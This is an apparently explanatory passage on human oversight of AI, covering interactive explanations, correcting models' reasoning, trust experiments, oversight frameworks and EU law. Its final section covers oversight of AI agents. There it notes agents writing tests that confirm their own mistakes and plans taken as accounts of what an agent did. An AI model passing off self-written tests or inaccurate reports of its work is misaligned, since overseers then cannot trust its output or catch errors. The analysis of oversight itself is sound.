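The loan experiment suggests that letting people do more with an explanation does not in itself help them catch more errors. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In that study, 18 machine-learning experts judged whether an image classifier was right. Some could direct the classifier's attention to different parts of the image and see its new prediction. They did this about twice per image and were right 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a static explanation.

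The successes are a better fit for the cost-benefit account of checking. The mathematics students found more errors without taking more time, and the formats that helped them mainly reduced how much they had to search and remember. The slider and the chatbot could both produce examples, but the slider took less effort. Some static explanations follow the same pattern. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. Unlike written reasoning, highlighting directs readers to something they can inspect without giving them more to read.

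None of these studies measured separately how much effort checking takes, so this is an inference from a handful of experiments. Interaction may still be needed, because no printed page could list every number that a reader might want to try in a theorem. When designers can't predict what people will want to check, interaction may be the easiest way to let them check it.

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers answer questions about factory data using either a chatbot or a dashboard. The task involved finding evidence but not explaining an AI's decisions. The chatbot reduced mental workload overall and saved time on easier tasks. Both advantages shrank as people had to combine more information, and neither tool was consistently more accurate. Asking a chatbot for one figure is easy, but comparing a dozen is harder when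 they are scattered through a conversation.

Easy checks also have to test what the user needs to know. In He and colleagues' experiment, every group with explanations could change an applicant's details and see the AI's new recommendation. People could learn from this how the AI behaves, but not whether the applicant is creditworthy. Similarly, the officer may find that raising the self-employed builder's income in the software turns his refusal into an approval, but she can find out what he earns only from his bank statements.

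Changing the inputs is much more useful for auditing the model, although people may not know which ones to change. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that unsupervised exploration may confuse people and can't guarantee that they learn what they need to. In the Northside case, the officer can quickly show that missed payments don't matter, but she won't discover that the postcode does unless she thinks to change it.

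Changing one input at a time can also mislead a loan officer. If a missed payment and a court judgment are each enough for a refusal, changing either one alone won't alter the decision, so she may conclude that neither matters. The loan applications in He and colleagues' experiment had eleven inputs. Trying one new value for each takes 11 trials, and trying every pair takes another 55. An officer with sixty files won't do that by hand, but a computer could run all 66 trials and list the ones that changed the decision, which would give her a static explanation.

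## Letting people correct the model

Suppose the officer runs those trials and finds that moving an applicant out of Northside turns a refusal into an approval. She now knows what is wrong with the software, but Northside applicants will keep losing 6 points until somebody changes it. She could report the problem to an engineer and wait, but in interactive machine learning she would correct the model herself and see the effect straight away.

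### Train, look, correct

*Interactive machine learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) proposed a loop in which users train a classifier, look at its results and correct them. The paper's tool, Crayons, sorted the pixels of an image into groups, such as skin and background. A user painted a few strokes on each, saw how the classifier sorted the whole image, and painted over the parts it had got wrong.

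Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, define interactive machine learning by its updates, which are immediate, small, and limited to one aspect of the model. They contrast it with a project in which biochemists criticised a grouping of proteins at a meeting with machine-learning specialists, then had to wait until the next meeting to see a new grouping.

A clerk who labels old loans for a training set may supply the same kind of data as a Crayons user, but he never sees how his labels affect the model, so he can't choose the next one to correct a mistake. Most Crayons users said they were looking for mistakes. Knox adds, in the lecture slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, that the person must intend to teach.

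In active learning, the system chooses which cases to ask people to label, usually those whose labels would be most informative. Amershi and colleagues describe a study in which people who taught a robot this way found its constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching.

### Right for the wrong reason

Labeling the right answer often doesn't correct a model's reason for a wrong one. Suppose the bank trained its software on 100 old files. The bank had refused all 40 applicants from Northside, each of whom had missed two payments, and approved the 60 from elsewhere, none of whom had missed any. Two rules fit all 100 files: refuse people from Northside, or refuse people who missed payments. More labels on similar files won't show which rule is right.

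Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, designed a method for this problem. They named it CAIPI, after the caipirinha, because it gets its explanations from LIME. At the bank it would work like this:

1. The software selects a file, usually one where its prediction is uncertain.
2. It predicts a refusal, and LIME lists the inputs that mattered. Here the only one is the Northside postcode.
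3. The officer responds. If the answer and the explanation are both right, she does nothing. If the answer is wrong, she gives the right one and can ignore the explanation. If the answer is right for the wrong reason, she marks the inputs that shouldn't have counted. She agrees with this refusal because of the missed payments, so she marks the postcode.
4. CAIPI makes one or more copies of the file. Each keeps the income, the missed payments and the refusal, but has a different postcode.
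5. The software retrains with the copies added, then selects another file.

If the officer corrects all 40 Northside files and CAIPI makes one copy of each, with a postcode from elsewhere, the two rules no longer fit equally well:

| | Files | Postcode rule fits | Missed-payments rule fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copies with a new postcode | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Teso and Kersting tested the copying step on photographs of clothing. They added a small patch to a corner of each image. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network trained on the patched training images got 48% of the test images right. With one corrective copy of every training image, it got 82% right, and more copies raised this above 85%.

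These corrections came from a simulated user who was always right and never missed anything, and few real people would correct tens of thousands of images. The type of model also matters. On a toy task where two rules fitted the data equally well, corrections steered one kind of classifier towards whichever rule Teso and Kersting chose, but had little effect on another kind, which could keep using both rules at once.

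### Putting the reason into the training goal

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, change what the model optimises instead of adding files. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Their loss has three parts:

loss = Σ −log(*p*) + λ₁ × Σ (*A* × slope)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

- *Right answers*: *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for a file. The closer *p* is to 1, the closer −log(*p*) is to zero.
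- *Right reasons*: the slope is how fast the model's log-probabilities, added up over the possible answers, change as one input changes. *A* is 1 if a person has marked that input as irrelevant for that file, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore pays a penalty for being sensitive to marked inputs and can use the others freely.
- *Small weights*: θ stands for the model's weights. Penalising large weights is a standard way to stop a model from fitting accidents in its training data.

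The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count. Suppose the software gives a Northside refusal a probability of 0.9, the officer has marked the postcode, and the postcode's slope is 1.6. The right-answers part is −log(0.9) = 0.11. If λ₁ is 0.05, the right-reasons part is 0.05 × 1.6² = 0.13. A model that reached the same 0.9 through missed payments alone would avoid the 0.13, so training pushes the weights toward relying on missed payments instead of the postcode.

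The two parts are about the same size here, as Ross and colleagues recommend. If λ₁ is far too large, the model fails to learn the answers and does no better than guessing. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deleting the marked inputs because people may mark the wrong ones. A penalty makes the model less likely to use an input but still allows it if the evidence is strong enough.

The researchers tested the loss on handwritten digits, adding a grey square whose shade revealed the digit in training but not in testing. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, the network got about 96% right, as did one trained on normal digits. In a simpler task with coloured images, marking just 50 of them (0.2% of the data, and a number of files an officer could plausibly mark) was enough to make a network switch rules, as long as every training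 batch included marked images.

This method doesn't suit postcodes well. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but an applicant either lives in Northside or doesn't, so the slope can be near zero even when changing the applicant's postcode would reverse the decision.

### When people make the corrections

The researchers supplied the corrections in both of those studies. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) had ordinary users supply them. In explanatory debugging, the system explains its predictions and the user corrects it by editing the explanation. Their prototype looked like an email program and sorted messages into hockey and baseball. It showed the words it relied on as a row of bars. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar up to make a word count more towards one sport, which had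 the same effect as adding extra occurrences of the word to that sport's training messages. The classifier was simple enough for the bars to show accurately how it worked, so each edit directly changed how it sorted messages.

The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. They had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible, starting from five labelled messages for each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full prototype, and the other 37 could only label messages. The table gives averages. Accuracy is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the classifier puts messages in a folder where they don't belong or misses ones that do.

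| | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | – | 61 |
| Accuracy of the classifier people used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy if rebuilt with every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who could edit explanations built better classifiers with fewer actions than people who could only give labels, and they didn't report a heavier workload. But the classifiers weren't quite comparable, because the labels-only version always used ten words, while people with explanations ended up with about 36. Kulesza and colleagues had found beforehand that going from 10 to 50 automatically chosen words made no difference, so the extra words probably don't explain the whole gap.

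The result reversed when the researchers later rebuilt each classifier using every word in the labelled messages. The labels-only group had labelled almost four times as many messages, enough for the classifier to learn which words were useful without people's edits. Editing explanations therefore seems most valuable when labels are scarce, as they are for the loan officer. However, she may be much less sure which inputs predict repayment than most people are that "goalie" suggests hockey.

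The gain in understanding was also uneven. People with explanations did well on questions about which words the classifier used. The classifier also considered how many messages were already in each folder. The explanation included this, but the same people scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it.

### Correcting a system can lower trust in it

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan asked 153 people to review 90 photographs from a system that drew boxes around human faces. One group only said whether the boxes were right. The other also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections after every 30 photographs.

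The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, so the system never learned anything. They included errors in the boxes on 18 of the 90 photographs for every participant. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

People who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less. The difference in trust was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ratings. It didn't depend on whether accuracy rose or fell, though Honeycutt and colleagues had expected trust to rise when the system appeared to improve in response to corrections. They suggest that fixing an error takes effort and makes the error easier to remember.

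The significance tests don't show whether the lower trust was a mistake, because they compare the two groups with each other and not with the system's true accuracy. All participants saw a system that was right 80% of the time. If the people who only reviewed the boxes guessed 87% and those who corrected them guessed 80%, then correcting improved their judgement. Guesses of 80% and 73% would give the same difference between the groups, but would mean that correcting made their judgement worse.

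The trust ratings look poorly calibrated. Participants noticed whether the system had got better or worse, but those who saw its accuracy rise to 90% didn't trust it significantly more than those who saw it fall to 70%. Equal trust would be fair for the session as a whole, since the total number of errors was the same, but it would be a poor guide to how carefully to check the next photograph.

A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), makes the effect look less certain. In the 2020 study, only the people who made corrections believed the system was learning. The follow-up tested these two factors separately with 107 people, reusing some of the 2020 data for half of the conditions. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference. People who corrected boxes thought the system had deteriorated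 more over the session than people who did not. The abstract also reports that feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was significant in this experiment.

The same paper reports two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, on a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the topic, and some also edited the list of five words behind each prediction. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Everyone's accuracy estimates rose over the session, although the system's actual accuracy stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues think corrections lower trust only when there is one right answer, as with faces, and not when users give an opinion on which words matter. They may be right, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

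Teso and Kersting found that seeing a model's reasons can change how much people trust it. They showed 17 students three sessions in which a system learned to classify tiny images. The predictions were the same in every session, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. Six students thought the system had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, 11 when the explanations settled on the correct rule, and 2 when the explanations didn't settle on it. Distrust was sensible when the explanations stayed wrong, because two right answers could easily be luck. The students only watched, so the study doesn't show whether they could have fixed the system.

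None of these trust experiments measured whether people accepted the system's mistakes, so they can't show whether lower trust would help or harm oversight.

### Teaching the wrong lesson

People can make a model worse even when they know what they want it to do. Amershi and colleagues describe experiments by Knox and Stone in which people trained a simulated frog to reach water by rewarding or punishing its moves. People tend to reward more often than they punish, so an algorithm that maximised its total reward could learn to keep the frog out of the water, because arriving would end the rewards. Knox and Stone solved this by designing an algorithm around the way people give rewards.

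CAIPI can magnify a user's mistake. If an officer wrongly marks missed payments as irrelevant and the system makes five copies, one click adds five misleading files to the training data. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when the corrections may be unreliable. Kulesza and colleagues included an unlimited undo button in their prototype so people could experiment without fear of permanent damage.

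A bank could also test each correction on old files before accepting it, but this can reject a good correction. The postcode rule and the missed-payments rule are both right on all 100 of its old files, so the test would show no benefit from switching. The flawed model can even score higher on such a test. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, the grey squares raised accuracy on the training images from 98% to 99.6% while greatly lowering it on the test images. The bank needs files on which the two rules disagree, such as those of Northside applicants with clean records.

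### Other people's decisions

Each of Kulesza and colleagues' participants had a private classifier, so a bad edit affected nobody else. The bank's officers share one model. Take the 100 applicants from the earlier Northside example, and suppose the officer's correction makes the software go by missed payments instead of postcode:

| | Applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside, missed two payments | 36 | Refused | Refused |
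| Northside, missed none | 4 | Refused | Approved |
| Elsewhere, missed two payments | 6 | Approved | Refused |
| Elsewhere, missed none | 54 | Approved | Approved |

She set out to remove an unfair penalty, and four people get loans as a result, but six others whose files she may never have opened lose theirs. The change may well be right, but she should know about those six before she makes it. After every edit, Kulesza and colleagues' prototype highlighted the messages whose predicted topic had just changed. The bank's software could similarly list the ten changed decisions and send them to a second officer.

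If loan officers share a model, those who disagree about whether an input is relevant will give it contradictory corrections, and somebody has to decide between them. Giving each officer a separate model would limit the harm a bad correction can do, but then an applicant's chance of a loan would depend on which officer handled the application.

### Corrections that miss the cause

CAIPI works only if the explanation reveals the problem. If the officer sees the false explanation that missed payments caused the Northside refusals, she will conclude that the software is right for the right reason. CAIPI will then not prompt her for a correction, and the postcode penalty will stay.

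Ross and colleagues found a case where LIME would have misled a user in this way. They combined measurements of breast tumours with irrelevant measurements of iris flowers. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered a network's accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network relied on them. But LIME identified only one important input, a tumour measurement, while the slopes showed that the network was using the flower measurements.

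Even an accurate explanation may not be enough to correct the model. Suppose the files also record the applicant's branch, and everyone in Northside uses the same one. CAIPI's copies have a new postcode but the old branch, so a rule that refuses everyone from that branch fits all 140 files. The software could stop using the postcode and still penalise the same people. If the next explanation lists the branch, the officer can mark that as well, but many other inputs may hint at where someone lives.

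Ross and colleagues offer a partial solution for people who don't know what to mark. They train a model, note which inputs it relied on most, and train another with a penalty for relying on those. Repeating this produces several models that rely on different inputs, and an expert can choose between them. With the handwritten digits, the second model did as well as one trained on normal images, although nobody had marked the grey squares. Some later models went back to using the squares, so the expert still has to check each model carefully.

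Another approach is to build a model around concepts that people can edit. A concept bottleneck model first predicts readable concepts, such as "low income" or "irregular earnings", and then computes its answer from them. An officer who sees "low income" on the self-employed builder's file could change it to "irregular earnings" and get a new recommendation. This corrects the builder's case, but the model will make the same mistake with the next builder unless the bank retrains it. Written feedback to a language model, such as "ignore the postcode", is similarly limited to the conversations that include it.

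Whichever method she uses, the officer can test the correction by editing files and running them again. Before the correction, giving the 40 Northside applicants postcodes from elsewhere would have turned every refusal into an approval. If this edit still reverses any decisions, the software is still using the postcode. Otherwise, she should try changing the branch.

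## The power to intervene and to contest

An officer who finds the postcode penalty can correct it only if the bank lets her. The fourth premise, that whoever finds an error can act on it, depends less on the explanation than on how the bank has set up her job.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person does this effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

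- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For software that assesses university applicants, it may be enough if she can disregard its output and report problems to the supplier.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
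- *Self-control*: she can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars may find the job so dull that she can't keep her mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

Explanations mainly help with the second condition. An officer with a perfect explanation could still fail on the other three. If her overrides go into a queue that nobody reads, she has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". If she is exhausted by the fiftieth file, her attention may fail. And if the bank pays her a bonus for each file she closes, she may not want to find errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper, acknowledges that designers can't stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions, but changing the bonus seems a more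 direct way to do that.

The definition is hard to refute because its conditions require only "sufficient" power and "suitable" access. We may not learn that an officer's knowledge was insufficient until she has missed something. The four conditions are more useful as a checklist for finding out why oversight failed.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are what make someone morally responsible, so it would be unfair to blame an officer for refusals she had no power to stop, though an employer may still do so. People in that position seem to feel less responsible too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than those who had one.

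### A missed bleed in three layers

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions but divide oversight among several people, in at least three layers. In their head-scan example, a tool flags scans that may show bleeding, highlights the relevant regions and moves urgent cases up the radiologist's list.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The tool's output, the scan and the patient's history | Override the output or get a second opinion |
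| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Error patterns, overrides and incident reports over many scans | Retrain the tool, or restrict or suspend its use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers and regulators | Audits and reports of harm | Order retraining or withdraw approval |

In every layer, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so, and that there be an action that would work in the circumstances.

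Suppose the tool fails to flag a scan with a small bleed. The information is available, because the radiologist can look at the scan herself. She may fail to detect the bleed if she is tired or someone interrupts her. If she notices a faint mark, she may misinterpret it as harmless because the tool didn't flag the scan. Once she recognises the bleed, she has the authority to correct the report and alert the neurosurgeons. But the tool has left this scan near the bottom of her list, so she may reach it too late for the patient. A better explanation might have helped her interpret the mark, but it wouldn't have led her to read the scan sooner.

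The systemic layer can reveal problems that no single radiologist could. Gaube and colleagues list a change of scanner among the reasons such tools fail. Suppose the tool normally misses 5% of bleeds but misses 20% on a new scanner. A radiologist who sees ten bleeds from that scanner in a month should expect two misses. But she would see two or more about 9% of the time even if the scanner made no difference, so she can't conclude much. A safety team that looks at 100 bleeds should expect 20 misses instead of 5, which is very unlikely to be chance. The team can then suspend the tool for that scanner. To detect the problem, though, the team needs radiologists to record their corrections. If a radiologist only fixes the report, her patient is protected but the team doesn't learn about the miss.

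If the hospital ignores the pattern, the compliance layer can force it to act, although regulators may get reports late or incomplete. More layers also make it easier for people to assume that somebody else is checking. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. They also applied it to air traffic control, insulin pumps and the head scans. These exercises helped them find gaps on paper but don't show whether organisations that use the framework prevent more harm.

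### The case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make things worse. His argument, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), has four steps:

1. Oversight policies assume that people can protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility.
2. The vast majority of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
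3. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes governments more willing to adopt flawed algorithms.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, its vendors and the policymakers who chose it are less accountable, because a person was supposed to catch the mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues add that the overseer can become a scapegoat for failures that designers or organisations caused. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green would put more responsibility on institutions and require evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

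Critics can dispute the second step. Most of the experiments on explanations support it, but people did catch errors when checking was easy, as with the highlighted mazes and the worked mathematics solutions. Sterz and colleagues point to other studies in which operators caught a system's errors, and to designs that divide the work differently. In one design, the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it automatically. Otherwise, a person must choose from the set. On certain tasks, restricting people's choices in this way made the decisions more accurate.

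This is a good reason to think that people and AI can work well together, but it is a weak reply to Green, because the design improves accuracy partly by taking away the person's power to correct the AI. She never sees the cases where the AI proposes a single answer, and in the other cases she can't choose the right answer if it isn't in the set.

Another reply is that imperfect oversight is better than none. The officer from earlier, who caught 4 of the software's 20 errors and made 2 correct answers wrong, still reduced mistakes from 20 to 18. But suppose the bank would have insisted on software with 10 errors if it hadn't expected her to check. Relying on her review would then have left applicants with 18 mistakes instead of 10. Whether oversight policies do harm therefore depends on how they affect the choice of system, and experiments on reviewers can't measure that.

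Another objection is that people who fail at real-time oversight may succeed at systemic oversight, such as Arcuschin and colleagues' test for religious bias, which used thousands of loan applications. Green could accept this, since it supports his case for giving institutions more of the work. His argument is strong against laws that treat the presence of a person as a safeguard, but much weaker against a law that requires organisations to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

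### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

Overseers may fail to correct an error even when they have the power to do so and the facts in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a marked student exercise. Each teacher saw a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, along with a mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for teachers who saw four right answers and 2 for those who saw only one. The researchers told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system, chosen at random. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

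The table shows how far their marks were from the fair one, on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The paper reports that this made the gap 22% larger, which is the adjusted difference divided by the average gap for a colleague's mark. The adjustment accounts for things like the teachers' subject, location and experience. Without it, the averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%.

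Most of the remaining error did not come from the AI label. Teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one, and the AI label added a few tenths of a point to that gap. An existing mark seems to influence people whoever set it.

The label had no significant effect on lenient marks. The interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but when Goulas and colleagues analysed harsh and lenient marks together, the label's effect differed significantly between the two.

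The researchers suggest that teachers accepted harsh AI marks because they saw the AI as more competent. This is hard to reconcile with the data, in which teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both cases. If teachers defer to markers they think are able, lower ratings should have led them to correct the AI more. The teachers also gave these ratings after entering their marks, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just done. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the experiment is good evidence that the label affected how teachers treated the harsh marks, but not good evidence of why.

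The task was also much easier than real marking. Each teacher reviewed one exercise, with no real student waiting for a grade, and the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity and time pressure could make people either defer to AI more or rely more on their own judgement.

### Letting the affected person object

Contestability is the ability of a person affected by an automated decision to challenge it and have it reconsidered, and it is separate from the overseer's power to intervene. A student who gets 5 for work that deserves 8 has a good reason to complain, and her complaint could get the mark corrected if the teacher doesn't do so unprompted. A loan officer can compare many files and may stop a mistake before it hurts anyone. The applicant usually finds out after the decision, but she may know facts about her own case that the officer doesn't,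 such as that one of her missed payments was a clerical error.

People only contest errors that they notice and that hurt them. Someone who gets a loan by mistake is unlikely to appeal, and someone who is wrongly refused may not realise it. Suppose the bank sends the false explanation about missed payments to all 40 Northside applicants whom the software refused because of their postcode. The 4 with clean records can see that it is wrong and appeal. The other 36 did miss two payments, so they have no reason to doubt it. If the bank had told all 40 that they would have got the loan with a different postcode, they could all have objected. Applicants need a faithful explanation to challenge the bank's real reasons.

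An appeal also has to reach someone who can judge it independently. If the officer reviewing it sees the same score and explanation, and overrides only one wrong output in five, most justified appeals may fail. The bank could ask a second officer to decide without seeing the score, and give her any new evidence from the applicant.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The Act counts software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so this would cover the bank's software if the bank operated in the EU. Where it is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

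- understand its capabilities and limitations, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

The list mostly covers causal power and epistemic access. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But neither article sets a minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A bank could provide explanations, a training course and an override button, and its officers might still catch only one error in five. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that is effective oversight, and Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal criteria are hard to turn into tests.

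Awareness of automation bias might help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), 93% of participants warned about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who got no warning. This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because people who said they noticed errors didn't necessarily correct them. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong also didn't differ significantly.

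None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

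For some products, the amendments also let the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, if other EU laws provide at least the same protection. The Commission must also write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 26, which include the oversight duties, but the amendments set no deadline.

Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep its old software without meeting the oversight duties. This gives the bank an incentive to leave the postcode penalty in place, because fixing it might count as a significant change and end the exemption.

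### What EU law gives the people affected

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

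The word "solely" leaves a possible loophole. A bank could have an officer approve whatever the software recommends, then argue that a human made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without protection, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it hadn't made the decision.

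The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a person at the end of the process. It concerned a score from an outside company, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when a bank's officer simply approves whatever the bank's own software recommends. The same reasoning could apply, because in both cases the automated output largely determines the result.

In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025, the Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The judgment establishes that the GDPR contains a binding right to an explanation of automated decisions covered by Article 22, a right that Wachter and colleagues had argued did not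 exist.

The explanation also has to be understandable. The Court said that providing a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation, would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

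The words "actually applied" also rule out explanations that are plausible but false. The Northside applicants should be given their postcode as the explanation, whatever their payment record. But an applicant with two missed payments has no obvious reason to suspect that the bank's explanation is false, so somebody with access to the software would have to check it.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses, because it also applies when a person makes the decision using a high-risk system's output. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 doesn't give them a right to have the decision reconsidered. If an officer weighed an application carefully and still wrongly refused it,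 the applicant could receive an explanation but couldn't contest the refusal under either article. Other laws can fill this gap. For many consumer loans, a 2023 EU directive gives applicants a right to request a review whenever the credit assessment involved automated processing of their data.

It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. The EU did not postpone the article itself, and *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the amendments left the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 unchanged. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it doesn't have to explain anything under Article 86 until December 2027. It could argue the same after that date if its software is older than that and the software's design hasn't changed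 significantly.

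## Human oversight of AI agents

A loan officer reviewing a recommendation judges one output, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) define a software agent as a system that plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment.

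Suppose the bank gives its officers an agent. An officer asks it to process the self-employed builder's application. It downloads his bank statements, adds up a year of earnings, looks up his credit record and drafts a decision. She sees a plan before it starts, requests for permission while it works, and a report at the end. All of these are partly explanations, so they help her only if they are true, they reveal mistakes, she reads them and she is still able to act. These conditions are harder to meet with an agent than with a single score, because a mistake in step 12 may be difficult to spot by step 200.

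### Before, during and after a task

People can oversee an agent at several points:

| When | What the person does | With the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Sets limits and agrees a plan | Forbids it to contact the builder's clients |
| During | Approves or refuses each action | Lets it open his bank statements |
| During | Watches and interrupts | Stops it when it reads the wrong year |
| After | Reviews the result | Compares the draft decision with the statements |

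Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers did much of their oversight in advance, by writing standing instructions, listing files the agent must never delete, drafting plans with it and dividing large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because small jobs finished quickly. Interrupting it didn't achieve much. One developer found that an agent never got back on track after being redirected, and had to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

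Most of the checking came afterwards, and the developers found it hard because they were reading code they hadn't written. If they asked the agent to fix one problem, they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. So they took shortcuts. Some treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was right. When they didn't know the programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent.

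Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which fits the cost-benefit account of why people skip checks. But a test is a weak check if the agent wrote it. An agent that mistakes the builder's winter earnings for his usual ones could write a test confirming that it averaged the winter months correctly. The interviews can't show how often such mistakes got through. Twelve of the developers also worked at the researchers' company. People who give agents longer tasks may find the results even harder to review.

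### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents impede oversight and weaken the skills it requires.

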